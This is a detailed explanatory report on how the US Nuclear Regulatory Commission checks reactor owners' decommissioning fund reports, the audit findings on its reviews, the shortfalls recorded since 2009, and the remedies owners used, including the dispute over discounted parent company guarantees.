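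Both documents describe the bond as covering the shortfall between the fund and the estimate. At the end of 2022, however, the fund held $288 million and the estimate was $873 million, so the bond could cover the $585 million shortfall only if future growth supplied the other $524 million. The bond's size therefore depended on decades of assumed earnings, and the NRC and owners have disagreed over how far an owner may discount a guarantee for such earnings. The 2025 finding may rest on the same combination of fund, bond and assumed growth, perhaps with a bond of a different size.

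The sale also came with a $400 million support agreement from Vistra, but that money is for running Beaver Valley and two other plants, for instance during a long outage. It is not part of the decommissioning assurance.

The formula would have set a much lower target, about $550 million, but allowed much less time for growth. Even with the seven-year credit, the owner would have needed about $514 million at shutdown, roughly $100 million more than the NRC projects. The higher estimate lets the owner count on growth during a long period of storage.

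That growth is uncertain. For the forecast to hold, the fund has to grow about 2% a year faster than the cost of decommissioning, on average, for decades. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024, the fund grew by 16.7% while the cost estimate rose by 18.6%. Four years that include the market fall of 2022 are too short a period to show whether the forecast will hold, but the fund will have to do considerably better in the years ahead.

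## What owners report and how the NRC checks it

The forecasts for Ginna, Vogtle 3 and Beaver Valley 1 start from figures supplied by the owners. An owner must file its funding status report by 31 March, with figures as of the previous 31 December. Most owners file every two years, but they must file yearly if the reactor is within five years of closing or the plant is involved in a merger or acquisition. Owners of closed reactors file a different yearly report. If several companies own a reactor, each reports on its own share.

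### The seven required items

A report on an operating reactor must contain at least:

1. the amount required for decommissioning
2. the amount in the fund at the end of the previous year
3. a schedule of the yearly amounts that the owner still has to collect
4. the assumptions behind the projection, such as how fast costs will rise and how much the fund will earn
5. any contracts on which the owner is relying
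6. any changes since the last report in how the owner provides assurance
7. any material changes to the trust agreement

In the NRC's summary of the 2025 reports, the required amount for Ginna (item 1) is $496 million and the fund (item 2) holds $670 million. The schedule of future deposits (item 3) is probably empty, since 2% growth (item 4) on the current balance accounts for almost all of the NRC's projection. Ginna is close enough to closure that its owner must report every year. Items 3 and 4 matter much more for Vogtle 3, which relies mostly on future deposits.

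The last three items concern the legal arrangements for the funding. A merchant owner that relied on its customers to pay for decommissioning would describe its contracts with them under item 5. If it replaced a surety bond with a parent company guarantee, it would report the change under item 6.

The list does not require owners to report the fund's investments or their own best estimate of the cost, both of which the NRC might want to know. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Decommissioning Funds Program* (2016) cites an industry representative who said that about 95% of reactor licensees had a site-specific estimate, though they did not necessarily send it to the NRC with their reports. Only four reactors' required amounts came from such an estimate in the 2025 round, so many owners probably report the formula minimum while keeping a more detailed figure on file.

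Owners give the NRC a detailed figure in the preliminary cost estimate, which is due about five years before closure. Under the guidance that GAO examined in 2012, NRC staff accepted this estimate if it was at least as high as the formula minimum and asked for more information if it was lower.

The balance reported under item 2 can match the bank statement and still overstate what is available for the work that the NRC regulates, because many owners keep money for spent fuel and site restoration in the same trust as their decommissioning money. The NRC issued guidance in 2009 on the need to tell these amounts apart, but in 2016 the inspector general's auditors found that owners were still counting money meant for other purposes towards decommissioning.

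### How staff review a report

NRC staff calculate the minimum required amount themselves, and much of this work has been automated since 2011. A lead analyst updates a master spreadsheet with each reactor's type, thermal power and closure date, and with the current factors for labour, energy and waste burial. The spreadsheet feeds these values into a template for each reactor. Another analyst types in the figures from the owner's report, such as the fund balance, and the template calculates the minimum.

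The review then goes through up to four steps, according to GAO's account of the procedure in force in 2012:

1. The reviewer adds the fund to any guarantees and compares the total with the formula minimum or the site-specific estimate, whichever is higher. If the total is high enough, the owner has shown reasonable assurance and the review ends.
2. If it is not, the reviewer projects the fund's growth through the decommissioning period and compares again.
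3. If the projected total is still too small, a second reviewer checks the finding.
4. If the second reviewer agrees, the NRC may ask the owner for more information and repeat the process.

By these rules Ginna would pass at the first step and Vogtle 3 at the second.

In this version of the procedure, the second reviewer was involved only when a fund looked too small, so a mistake that made a weak fund look adequate would have ended the review at step 1 or 2 without anyone else seeing it. By 2015 the NRC had closed this gap, at least in its written procedure. A second analyst checked the typed figures in every review, and a quality assurance reviewer then rechecked a random sample.

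Five staff members worked on the 2015 reviews, which covered 104 reports and about $53 billion. For the 2025 reports, the staff used a procedure dated May 2023, according to Kock.

### Errors in the NRC's own calculations

The inspector general's 2016 audit tested this double-checking by examining 26 of the 104 reviews from 2015. Six used an outdated figure for the reactor's thermal power because the staff had failed to record that the owner had received permission to run it at higher power. In four of the six cases, the mistake led to a wrong base amount. The other two reactors were above the 3,400 MWt threshold, so the mistake didn't change their base amounts.

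A second analyst checked each of the six reviews, but none of them noticed the error in thermal power. They were asked to verify the figures that a colleague had typed in from the owner's report. Thermal power came from the master spreadsheet, so checking it was probably nobody's job.

The errors likely had little effect on the minimums. If the NRC missed a 100 MWt power increase at a mid-sized pressurized-water reactor, the base amount would be $0.88 million too low in 1986 dollars. For a Midwest reactor with no compact disposal site, that is about $4.7 million at 2024 prices, or roughly 1% of its minimum. The staff recalculated all six minimums and found no shortfalls. Still, almost a quarter of the sample had an error in one of the few reactor facts the formula uses, and the NRC itself had approved the power increases.

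The auditors also found that several people could edit the master spreadsheet. Staff recalled that someone used to lock it but did not know why this had stopped. The NRC could not produce records of the training that its procedure required, and one reviewer said they had received no training. The agency also had no written instructions for reviewing reports on closed reactors, so staff adapted the ones for operating reactors.

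The NRC has since dealt with most of this. A 2017 revision of the staff's instructions covers closed reactors as well as operating ones. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's web page *Audit NRCs Decommissioning Funds Program* tracks the audit's nine recommendations, and it listed only two as open after the NRC's March 2025 update. Both concern what owners may spend the money on. The auditors wanted a clearer definition of a legitimate decommissioning expense and clearer guidance on when an owner needs an exemption. The staff tied both to a wider rule on decommissioning, which they had sent to the commissioners in January 2024 and, at the time of the update, expected to publish in November 2025.

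In 2021, another audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Oversight of the Adequacy of Decommissioning Trust Funds*, recommended a central system for tracking annual reviews and clearer guidance to make sure that staff completed all of them. The staff set up the tracking system, and the Office closed that recommendation after inspecting the system.

However, a further assessment again identified documented policies, procedures and workflows among the areas for improvement. The consultancy Crowe carried it out for the inspector general, and the American Nuclear Society described it in *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (November 2025).

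### Checking that the money is there

A correct calculation is of little use if the reported balance is wrong. In 2006 the inspector general found that the NRC relied on owners' figures without verifying them, and recommended that trustees report balances directly to the agency.

According to the NRC's *Recommendation to Sunset the Decommissioning Trust Fund Spot-Check Program* (2015), the staff objected that regulations already required owners to give complete and accurate information, and that a trustee could file false figures just as an owner could. The second argument is weak because an owner with too little money has a reason to overstate its fund, whereas a trustee would usually gain nothing by helping it. Two separate reports would also expose honest mistakes.

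The commissioners sided with the staff in May 2006 but asked what other agencies did. State commissions and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees utilities' financial reporting, also relied on figures from the owners. The staff then proposed a compromise, which the commissioners approved in January 2008. NRC employees would visit owners' offices and compare the trustee's original statements with the balances in the reports.

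The first visit was on 23 April 2008 at the Baltimore headquarters of Constellation Energy Group, and covered Ginna and four other reactors. By October 2010, staff had carried out 136 reviews at 35 locations. They told GAO that no owner had overstated its balance. One owner had understated its balance in the 2009 report on Crystal River 3 in Florida, but the fund met the requirement even at the lower figure, and the NRC treated the error as a minor violation.

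GAO was less sure what the reviews had established. Reviewers used a one-page form with "yes" and "no" boxes to record whether the balances matched. In 49 of the 136 reviews, the reviewer ticked neither box or both. Some wrote only "no problem", while others noted both balances. As of October 2011, the NRC still had no written procedure for the visits.

This leaves 87 reviews with a clear answer on the form. For the other 49, the evidence is mainly what officials told GAO afterwards. The missing ticks probably reflect carelessness with forms and not hidden shortfalls, since a reviewer who found a large discrepancy would be unlikely to forget to tick a box. But the visits were meant to provide a record so that no one had to rely on trust, and in more than a third of cases they failed to do so.

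In 2012 the NRC agreed with GAO that it should document the review procedure and continue the reviews in a cost-effective way. Three years later the staff proposed ending them. They were checking about six randomly chosen plants a year, which took 30% of one employee's time and about $12,000 in travel. They had visited nearly all reactor owners and found no significant misreporting. The commissioners approved the proposal in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2015), dated 26 February, and told the staff to keep looking for activities that were not returning the expected value.

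Since then the NRC has checked balances only "as needed". According to the NRC's *Reactor Decommissioning Financial Assurance Working Group Final Report* (2020), the staff consider a check in four situations:

- a court convicts an owner of financial fraud, or prosecutors indict it
- an owner or its parent declares bankruptcy
- a licensing action, such as a sale, reveals a significant drop in the fund that could affect decommissioning
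- the staff substantiate an allegation that an owner misstated its balance or withdrew money improperly

By April 2020, NRC staff had not carried out any checks under this system. More than one owner had gone bankrupt in the meantime, but the staff judged that they already knew enough about those owners' finances.

The NRC had reasonable grounds for stopping the visits. The visits had covered almost the whole industry without finding an inflated balance, and an independent trustee makes one harder to hide. However, random checks work partly because owners expect them, so a clean record does not show how owners would behave without them. Most of the new triggers also require somebody else to discover the problem first. Stopping the visits saved only $12,000 in travel and a third of a staff position, while the funds hold more than $50 billion.

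### Who checks the investments

The NRC has done even less to verify that merchant owners' funds obey its investment limits. When GAO looked in 2012, the NRC had never reviewed compliance. NRC officials said they lacked the staff and financial expertise. FERC sets the investment standards for public utilities' funds, but its officials said they reviewed compliance only if someone reported a problem. Two people in the industry told GAO that a small but growing number of owners were considering investing in hedge funds.

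GAO recommended that the NRC consider reviewing a sample of investments, and the NRC agreed to consider it. In *Consideration of Government Accountability Office Recommendation to Review Samples of Licensees' Decommissioning* (2015), NRC staff said they would change nothing. They pointed out that federal banking regulators examine trust departments every two or three years and can check whether a trustee is following the trust agreement, which includes the NRC's limits. Every state also had a law requiring trustees to invest prudently, or a similar law.

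Bank examiners could check a decommissioning trust, and they are certainly better qualified to do so than nuclear regulators, but the NRC's argument doesn't show that they actually check. An examiner at a large bank has many trusts to choose from and may never review a reactor's. State prudence laws are also a poor substitute for the NRC's specific limits, since a prudent investor could well buy some shares in a nuclear company.

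The inspector general returned to the subject in the 2021 audit, arguing that the NRC, as the primary regulator, has a basic obligation to make sure owners follow its rules. The inspector general recommended that the agency periodically assess whether trustees were complying, for instance by talking to the regulators who supervise them. NRC staff reported in *Status of Recommendation Number 4* (2023) that they had contacted federal oversight agencies. They then dropped the effort to learn more, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC staff end effort to further police investing compliance in decommissioning trusts* (2023). The inspector general accepted the staff's response and closed the recommendation. The NRC thus appears to be relying on the banking regulators much as it did in 2015.

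### What reporting costs

Federal agencies have to estimate the burden of the paperwork they impose. The NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50 Decommissioning* estimates the yearly burden on industry at 12,786 hours, or $3,835,800 at $300 an hour. NRC staff would spend 1,526 hours on the material, at a cost of $457,800.

| Industry's yearly burden (hours) | 2021 estimate | Draft estimate |
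|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 4,045 | 4,167 |
| Keeping records | 10,877 | 8,619 |
| Total | 14,922 | 12,786 |

Most of the work is keeping records, and the total fell mainly because owners now store more of them electronically.

These figures cover all the decommissioning paperwork under this part of the regulations, including funding reports, records of radioactive spills, plans for ending a licence and applications for new reactors. The 4,167 reporting hours cover 55 responses, an average of about 76 hours each. The NRC estimated eight hours per response in 1998, but the newer average includes much larger documents, so the increase does not show that the funding reports have become harder to write.

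Even the full $3.8 million comes to only about one dollar a year for every $25,000 in the funds of operating and closed reactors. The formula helps keep the cost down because owners do not need a new engineering study for each report.

The NRC also stated in the draft that no similar information was available from other sources. This appears to conflict with GAO's finding that public utilities, which owned about half of the operating reactors in 2012, file yearly statements with FERC that summarise their decommissioning funds' balances and investments. Comparing the two sets of figures would be an easy check for those reactors, though the owner supplies both. It would not help with merchant owners, for whom the NRC's investment limits matter most.

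### How often and how publicly

Owners still report every two years. Some utilities asked unsuccessfully in 1998 for an interval of three or five years. In the draft paperwork filing, the NRC called the current frequency essential for protecting workers and the public. The regulation was unchanged when Kock wrote to the commissioners in February 2026, and the staff were preparing for the next round of reports in 2027.

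Since 2017, the NRC staff have taken longer to send the commissioners a summary of the owners' reports. The NRC's web page *Decommissioning Funding Status Reports* lists many of the summaries and gives dates from which the delay can be calculated. From 2009 to 2015, the staff sent the summary six or seven months after the March deadline. They took 16 months for the 2017 reports, about nine months for each of the next three rounds, and ten months for the 2025 reports. The balances in the 2025 summary were 13 months old when it appeared. An owner whose fund fell sharply in January 2025 might not have had to report the new balance until March 2027.

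From 2027 the staff plan to send the commissioners the summary as a short note, of the kind that normally goes to their assistants, instead of a formal paper. The note will name any owners with deficiencies and assess their plans for correcting them. Kock expects this to be more efficient and promises that the summary will still come every two years, on a similar timetable. The staff will also continue to publish a table of each reactor's funding figures.

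For most reactors the public will lose little, since the table's figures are enough to show that a fund like Ginna's is in good shape. Reactors like Beaver Valley 1, which passed on grounds that the table does not give, are harder to judge. Kock committed the staff to publishing the table but did not say whether they would publish the note. If they do not, outsiders will be able to see which funds look weak but not what the NRC thinks of the owners' plans to fix them.

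## The shortfalls the reports have shown

In March 2009, owners had to report what their funds had been worth at the end of 2008, during the financial crisis. According to the NRC's *2009 Summary of Decommissioning Funding Status Reports for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009), 27 of the 104 operating reactors did not have adequate funding. The shortfalls ranged from $500,000 to $199 million per reactor and totaled more than $2.4 billion.

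### Who fell short in 2009

Six parent companies owned all 27 reactors, and Exelon's eight accounted for nearly half of the missing money.

| Parent company | Reactors short | Total shortfall ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Exelon | 8 | 1,142 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | 6 | 633 |
| Entergy | 5 | 348 |
| FPL Energy | 3 | 137 |
| Constellation | 4 | 86.5 |
| FirstEnergy | 1 | 67 |

Shortfalls were much more common among merchant owners than among regulated utilities. Of the 28 reactors with only merchant owners, 16 fell short, compared with 9 of the 67 that belonged to regulated utilities and 2 of the 9 with mixed ownership. The NRC put the combined rate for merchant and mixed ownership at 18 out of 36, or half, although its table adds up to 37 reactors in those two groups.

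Part of this difference comes from the rules, since a merchant owner can't count on future payments from customers. But merchant funds had also lost more, an average of 18% per reactor in two years, compared with 11% for regulated utilities. That is probably because many merchant owners had prepaid and were no longer making deposits, while utilities were still adding customers' money to their funds.

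Some counts of the reactors that fell short give 26 instead of 27, even within the same NRC paper, because they leave out Limerick 1 in Pennsylvania. Exelon's report included a plan to cover that reactor's shortfall, and the staff accepted the plan, so they counted 27 shortfalls as of December 2008 and 26 as of September 2009. A June press release from the NRC (2009) had already left out Limerick 1, naming 26 reactors at 18 plants. However, the staff again reported an unresolved shortfall at Limerick 1 in 2011.

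In the press release, an NRC official said the shortfalls were "not a current safety issue". That was reasonable, since the reactors were still running and most had years left to catch up. But the NRC had already credited owners with much of that catching up when it arrived at its count of 27. The funds held $31.3 billion in all, or 67% of the total formula minimum, which implies a minimum of about $46.7 billion and a gap of more than $15 billion. The NRC found only $2.4 billion missing because owners could count assumed growth, guarantees and, for regulated utilities, later deposits. Only 14 of the 104 reactors had enough in their funds to cover the minimum if they had closed that day.

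### Why the funds fell behind

Two years earlier the funds had held $35.8 billion, or 84% of the total minimum. The most obvious cause of the decline was the fall in the markets. Duff and Phelps, an investment manager cited by the NRC, estimated that decommissioning funds lost about 20.3% between December 2007 and December 2008. The S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 38.6% over the same period. The funds did better because they typically held about 40% of their money in bonds.

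The staff doubted that the fall in share prices fully explained the shortfalls. Shares had fallen almost as far between 2000 and 2002, by 36%, and the funds had held up better. The staff thought the main reason might be that owners made larger deposits in the years after deregulation. Before 2003, owners deposited an average of $1.5 billion a year, according to Duff and Phelps, but in 2008 they deposited only $562 million.

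Several things had reduced the deposits. When merchant companies bought plants, the funds often received a single large payment that replaced yearly deposits. Licence extensions let other owners spread their remaining deposits over more years. Owners also deposited less when share prices rose, because their funds then seemed to be on track. This is risky because it leaves a fund with the least new money coming in just before a market falls.

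If owners had deposited $1.5 billion a year in 2007 and 2008, instead of roughly the 2008 amount each year, they would have put in nearly $1.9 billion more. The funds shrank by $4.5 billion over those two years, so the extra deposits could have offset around two fifths of the fall. The comparison is rough because the deposit figures also cover some closed plants.

The total formula minimum also rose by nearly 10%, from about $42.6 billion to $46.7 billion, as calculated from the NRC's percentages. The smaller funds account for about 10 points of the 17-point drop in coverage from 84% to 67%, and the higher minimum accounts for about 7. Even if the funds had immediately recovered to $35.8 billion, they would have covered only 77% of the new minimum.

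### The results since 2009

Each round of reports gives balances for the end of the previous year. The totals for the 2015 and 2017 rounds below are sums of the individual balances in the NRC's tables. The others are the NRC's own totals.

| Round | Operating reactors | Reactors short at year-end | Total funds ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 104 | 27 | 31.3 |
| 2011 | 104 | At least 1 | 40.4 |
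| 2013 | 104 | 4 | 45.7 |
| 2015 | 99 | 3 | 49.0 |
| 2017 | 100 | 0 | 53.4 |
| 2019 | 98 | 3 | 56.5 |
| 2021 | 95 | 0 | 71.1 |
| 2023 | 93 | 0 | 67 |
| 2025 | 94 | 0 | 84 |

The NRC's *Summary Findings Resulting from the Staff Review of the 2013 Decommissioning Funding* (2013) lists four reactors with shortfalls: Beaver Valley 1, Perry, Palisades in Michigan and Point Beach 2 in Wisconsin. In 2015 the three reactors with shortfalls were Braidwood 1 and 2 and Byron 2, all Exelon reactors in Illinois. All 100 reactors passed in the 2017 round, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Power Operators Uniformly Show Decommissioning Funding Assurance, NRC Says* (2018). Beaver Valley 1 and Perry fell short again in 2019, along with Clinton in Illinois, according to the NRC's *Summary of Staff Review and Findings of the 2019 Decommissioning Funding Status* (2019).

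These ten findings concern only eight reactors, all with merchant owners. Beaver Valley 1 fell short in 2009, 2013 and 2019, and its projected balance in the 2025 table is still the lowest of any reactor, relative to the amount required. Shortfalls ended within a few years of the crisis for most of the industry but recurred at a few merchant plants.

The total has fallen only once since 2009, from $71.1 billion to about $67 billion in the NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2023 Decommissioning Funding* (2023). Market losses were one reason. The NRC had also moved three closed reactors, Palisades and Indian Point 2 and 3 in New York, to its list of reactors in decommissioning, which removed their funds from the total. Those funds had held $1.7 billion at the end of 2016, so removing them may explain close to half of the decline.

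Closures also removed some of the weaker funds from the count. The NRC named 26 reactors in its 2009 press release, and 22 of them were still on the operating list in the 2025 round. Vermont Yankee, Duane Arnold in Iowa, Indian Point 2 and Palisades had left the list, although Palisades returned to operating status in August 2025. Eleven of the remaining 22 now have at least the full amount required.

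### Total funds and total requirements in 2025

The funds in the NRC table for 2025 add up to $84.6 billion and the required amounts to $57.5 billion, so the funds hold 147% of what the owners must eventually provide.

| End of year | Funds as a share of required amounts |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 84% |
| 2008 | 67% |
| 2016 | 99% |
| 2024 | 147% |

The required total for 2024 includes some site-specific estimates well above the formula minimum. With the formula alone, the percentage would be slightly higher.

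In the 2025 round, 70 of the 94 reactors held at least their required amount without counting future growth or deposits, compared with 14 of 104 in 2009. This is better evidence of recovery than the drop in the number of shortfalls from 27 to zero, because it does not depend on a forecast.

The funds for the other 24 reactors fell short of the required amounts by about $3.5 billion in all. Three of the newest reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 and Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, account for $1.4 billion of this, which is unsurprising since their owners have had little time to save. Beaver Valley 1 accounts for another $561 million.

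The industry's $27 billion surplus does not help these reactors. St. Lucie 1 in Florida has 3.6 times its required amount, but its owner has no duty to pay for Beaver Valley. An industry total can show how much the industry could lose before most funds fell short, but not whether a particular owner will have enough.

If every fund again lost 20.3%, as in 2008, the total would fall to about $67 billion, still 117% of the required amounts. If each reactor's projected balance at closure also fell by 20.3%, five reactors would be below the requirement: Beaver Valley 1, Perry, Clinton, Cooper in Nebraska and Summer in South Carolina. Some of these might still pass because their funds would grow during decommissioning, and Perry already has a longer licence than the table assumes. The calculation is crude, since future deposits and guarantees would not shrink with the market, but losses on this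 scale would clearly cause fewer shortfalls now than the 2008 losses did.

All of these percentages use the amounts that the NRC requires. Callan instead compared funds with estimated decommissioning costs of about $89 billion and found that those costs were 78% funded in 2017, up from 70% in 2016. Its study also covered ten reactors that were no longer operating, so the two measures are not directly comparable. Still, a fund that meets the NRC's requirement may fall well short by another measure.

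### Markets, new money and longer licences

Between the end of 2008 and the end of 2024, the decommissioning funds of operating reactors grew by about $53 billion, even though there were ten fewer reactors. The average fund tripled from about $300 million to $900 million, while the average requirement rose by a little over a third, from about $450 million to $610 million.

New deposits can explain only a small part of this growth. Owners deposited $562 million in 2008. At that rate, they would have added about $9 billion over the 16 years, or a sixth of the increase. According to Callan, deposits had fallen below $300 million a year by 2017. Its *Nuclear Decommissioning Trusts* reports a further 15% drop between 2019 and 2020.

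Most of the recovery must therefore have come from investment returns. In 2017, for example, RadWaste Monitor reported that the funds in Callan's study grew by $5.5 billion, which Callan attributed largely to the markets. Deposits that year could have accounted for only about 5% of the increase.

Returns are easier to separate from deposits at Braidwood 1, because its owner planned no further deposits. The reactor's fund grew 70%, from $293 million in January 2016 to $498 million at the end of 2024, while the formula minimum rose only 8%.

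Licence extensions give a fund more time to grow without adding money to it. At 2% growth, another 20 years of operation reduces the amount an owner needs today by about a third. Exelon resolved all three shortfalls from the 2015 round this way.

In the NRC's *2015 Decommissioning Funding Status Report*, the staff projected shortfalls of $6 million at Braidwood 1, $15 million at Braidwood 2 and $83 million at Byron 2. Exelon Generation (2015) had attributed these shortfalls to new, higher site-specific cost estimates, which ranged from $780 million to $850 million per reactor.

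Ten months later, Exelon told the NRC in its *Report on Status of Decommissioning Funding for Braidwood Station* (2016) that it had resolved all three shortfalls. The funds together held $41 million less than at the end of 2014, but the NRC had extended the licences by 20 years, and Exelon now compared the funds with the formula minimum of $519 million per reactor instead of its own higher estimates. At 2% growth, the $293 million in Braidwood 1's fund would reach about $539 million by the new closing date in 2046. By the old date in 2026, it would have reached only about $363 million, short of even the lower target.

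The rules allow all of this, and if a reactor does run for another 20 years, its fund has another 20 years to grow. Still, an outsider might think that nothing had been fixed. When Utility Dive asked about the shortfalls, an Exelon spokesman pointed to an NRC document that listed a cost of $492 million for Braidwood 1 and a fund of $322 million. Utility Dive called the $170 million difference a shortfall. The NRC did not count it as one, because its staff projected in the *2017 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* that the fund would reach $585 million by the time the reactor closed.

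Of the 91 reactors in both the 2015 and 2025 tables, 23 now have closing dates 20 years later. By the end of 2024, 15 of these held their full required amounts, so they no longer needed the extra years to meet the requirement. The other eight, two each at Braidwood, Byron, Limerick and Sequoyah, still depended on future growth or deposits. Licence extensions helped clear shortfalls in the mid-2010s, but high investment returns have since made the extensions much less important overall.

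### What a year-end balance can miss

A fund's value on 31 December can be misleading in either direction. Share prices were low at the end of 2018, so the funds for Clinton and Perry fell short. Perry's fund had recovered by the end of January. Exelon Generation (2019) reported Clinton's shortfall on 1 April, but the NRC confirmed that the fund had been adequate again since 28 February. The funds for Palisades and Point Beach 2 had also grown enough to cover their shortfalls by the time their owners filed the 2013 reports. So four of the seven shortfalls in those two rounds disappeared within about three months as the funds grew.

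A fund might also pass because the market rose briefly at the end of December. This would attract less attention, because nobody has to explain a pass and the owner may not report again for two years. In December 2009 Sherwood Martinelli, a member of the public, petitioned the NRC to require yearly reports and extra deposits within 90 days of any shortage. The NRC (2011) denied the petition.

Even yearly reports would not show a crash that reversed before December. US share prices fell sharply in March 2020 but ended the year higher than they began it. Missing such a crash does little harm if a reactor has decades left to run, but it would matter more if the owner were about to start paying for dismantling.

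The required amount can also be out of date. The NRC ran short of money for the contractor that calculates waste burial costs and published no new figures for the 2015 reports (NRC, 2014). In 2016, when Exelon declared its shortfalls resolved, it was still using a burial factor based on 2012 data.

A balance can also change for reasons unrelated to markets. The funds for the two reactors at the Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan fell by about $150 million between the 2015 and 2017 rounds. The owner told the NRC that it had moved money to pay for managing spent fuel. Both reactors still passed, but the NRC asked for more information.

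The most serious omission is the possibility of early closure, since a fund's projected growth depends on the plant's remaining life. Byron 2 passed in 2016 because Exelon could assume that it would run until 2046. In September 2020 the company announced that it would close both Byron reactors within about a year, and its next funding report did not show reasonable assurance for either. After Illinois passed an energy law that supported the plant, Exelon withdrew its closure plans on 15 September 2021, and both reactors passed again. The NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2021 Decommissioning Funding* (2021), completed that December, reported no shortfalls among the 95 operating reactors.

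## What the NRC does when a fund falls short

When a fund falls short, NRC staff call the owner to go over the figure, ask for a plan to correct the shortfall, and follow up until the fund and any guarantees cover the required amount. They did this most in 2009, when 27 reactors fell short. A shortfall does not by itself bring a fine or an order to pay.

### From a phone call to a plan

Owners had to file their reports by the end of March 2009. In June the NRC notified those with shortfalls, according to AP's *NRC looks at nuke plant shutdown fund* (2009). NRC staff then called these owners to explain the agency's calculations, discuss the size of each shortfall and set a date for a plan to address it. All the plans had arrived by 4 September, about five months after the reports were due.

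In October the NRC staff still had questions about several plans. They were discussing how some owners had valued their shortfalls and whether to accept cost estimates that assumed long periods of safe storage.

For a utility that builds up its fund gradually, staff also look at the planned deposits. They consider whether the deposits are fairly level or rise steeply in later years, and how much of the utility's revenue they will take. Staff also consider whether operating problems might close the plant early, and whether the fund could at least pay to put the plant into storage.

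In *Decommissioning Funding Assurance* (2009), a public statement on the shortfalls, the NRC said it was ready to require more deposits or other backing. It also said that its analysis gave no credit for hoped-for market gains or licence extensions. The NRC does count extensions once it has approved them, which is how Exelon later cleared its 2015 shortfalls.

### How long an owner has

Under the guidance that GAO described in 2012, a merchant owner had two years from filing its report to correct a shortfall, and a rate-regulated owner had five. The merchant owner's deadline fell when its next regular report was due. Rate-regulated owners probably got longer because rate-setting is slow. The Pennsylvania utility PECO, for example, adjusts its decommissioning charge only once every five years.

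When NRC staff were revising their guidance in 2009, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected to how the staff interpreted the regulation on timing. The disputed provisions require an owner to provide assurance for at least the minimum amount and to adjust that amount every year. Read strictly, they might require an owner to correct a shortfall within months.

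At an NRC workshop in March 2011, Exelon asked for two years to make up a shortfall. It said an owner in a hurry might change the fund's investments to try to win back losses, which would distort a long-term strategy and trigger taxes on past gains. It also said a letter of credit would be very expensive in a financial crisis, if a bank would issue one at all.

These are good reasons not to demand a bank's backing within weeks of a crash, but weaker reasons not to demand cash, since an owner can make a deposit without selling any of the fund's investments. The revised guidance, published in October 2011, gives merchant owners two years to make up a shortfall and utilities five.

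### Ways to close the gap

| Remedy | What changes | Does it add money to the fund? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The owner pays into the trust | Yes |
| Parent company guarantee, letter of credit or bond | Another company promises to pay | Only if that company has to pay |
| Waiting for growth | The investments may recover | Only if markets rise |
| Licence extension | The forecast includes more years of growth before closure | No |
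| Plan for long safe storage | The forecast includes more years of growth after closure | No |

In February 2009 a senior Exelon executive told colleagues by email that if a fund fell below the minimum, the company could deposit the missing amount, provide a parent company guarantee or use another mechanism such as a letter of credit. To provide the guarantee, the parent would need net tangible assets worth six times that amount.

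Licence extensions and storage plans change only the forecast. An extension at least commits the NRC to letting the reactor run longer, although the owner may still close it early, while a storage plan commits the owner to very little. Exelon, for example, told the NRC in its 2011 funding report that it had not decided how to decommission any of its reactors. It had selected the calculations "to demonstrate adequacy of funding" and might later choose a different approach that also met the NRC's requirements.

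### What happened to three of the 2009 owners

Exelon had eight of the 27 reactors. In 2010 its parent company issued guarantees of $69 million for Braidwood 1, $63 million for Braidwood 2 and $87 million for Byron 2. The total of $219 million was less than a fifth of the shortfall the NRC had found across Exelon's reactors. Market growth and revised calculations probably account for much of the rest.

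In March 2011 Exelon reported that, based on fund balances at the end of 2010, the three reactors no longer needed the guarantees and that it would cancel them. All three fell short again in the 2015 round.

Limerick 1 took longer. Exelon (2013) told investors that a $115 million parent company guarantee covered the NRC's minimum for that reactor, and the NRC accepted this in its 2013 review. Exelon Generation had cancelled that guarantee too by the time of its 2015 funding report.

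The Tennessee Valley Authority had six reactors with shortfalls. It sets its own rates, so it could collect the missing money from customers over time. None of its reactors was among the four with shortfalls in the 2013 round.

Entergy had five such plants, including Vermont Yankee, for which it provided a parent company guarantee. Entergy later notified the NRC that the plant no longer needed the guarantee and that the company would withdraw it after the required 120 days. The fund's balance was sufficient, but NRC staff refused to agree, according to VermontBiz's *NRC says Entergy must still guarantee Vermont Yankee decommissioning pending lawsuits*. They reasoned that a civil court case involving Entergy might affect the plant's funding.

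In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2012), Commissioner Ostendorff noted that all but one licensee had resolved the shortfalls reported in 2009. The exception was probably Exelon, since NRC staff had reported in 2011 that its Limerick 1 reactor had an unresolved shortfall.

### The dispute over discounted guarantees

Once owners began to use guarantees, they and the NRC disagreed about how large a guarantee had to be. Suppose a fund needs another $100 million today to be on track for a reactor's closure in 30 years. At the permitted 2% a year, $100 million in cash would grow to $181 million by then. The industry wanted to guarantee $100 million and raise the figure each year. The NRC staff wanted owners to guarantee $181 million from the start.

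The difference matters to the parent because the financial test requires assets of six times the guarantee, which would be $600 million under the industry's method and about $1.09 billion under the staff's. The discount is larger over longer periods. *Present Value Discounting of Parent Company Guarantee for Decommissioning Financial Assurance* (Fredrichs, 2011) gives an example in which discounting reduces a cost of $405 million to a guarantee of $171 million.

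NEI argued that a guarantee should receive the same credit for growth as money in a trust fund. NEI and Exelon added that the financial test already limited how much a parent could guarantee. The industry also cited the sales of Nine Mile Point and Millstone as precedents.

The staff replied that a guarantee is not cash and so cannot earn anything. Borchardt (2011), in *Options to Evaluate Requests to Use Discounted Parent Company Guarantees*, set out several further objections as the NRC's executive director for operations:

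- An owner with a cheap guarantee has less reason to keep making deposits.
- The formula covers only the bulk of the cost, so a discount would reduce an amount that is already incomplete.
- A promise to raise the guarantee every year is not enforceable unless the NRC makes it a condition of the licence.
- Full guarantees were not expensive. Exelon had told the March 2011 workshop that its $219 million in guarantees had no direct or indirect costs.

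New York's attorney general also opposed discounts, on the ground that they would shift risk to states, local communities and tribal governments.

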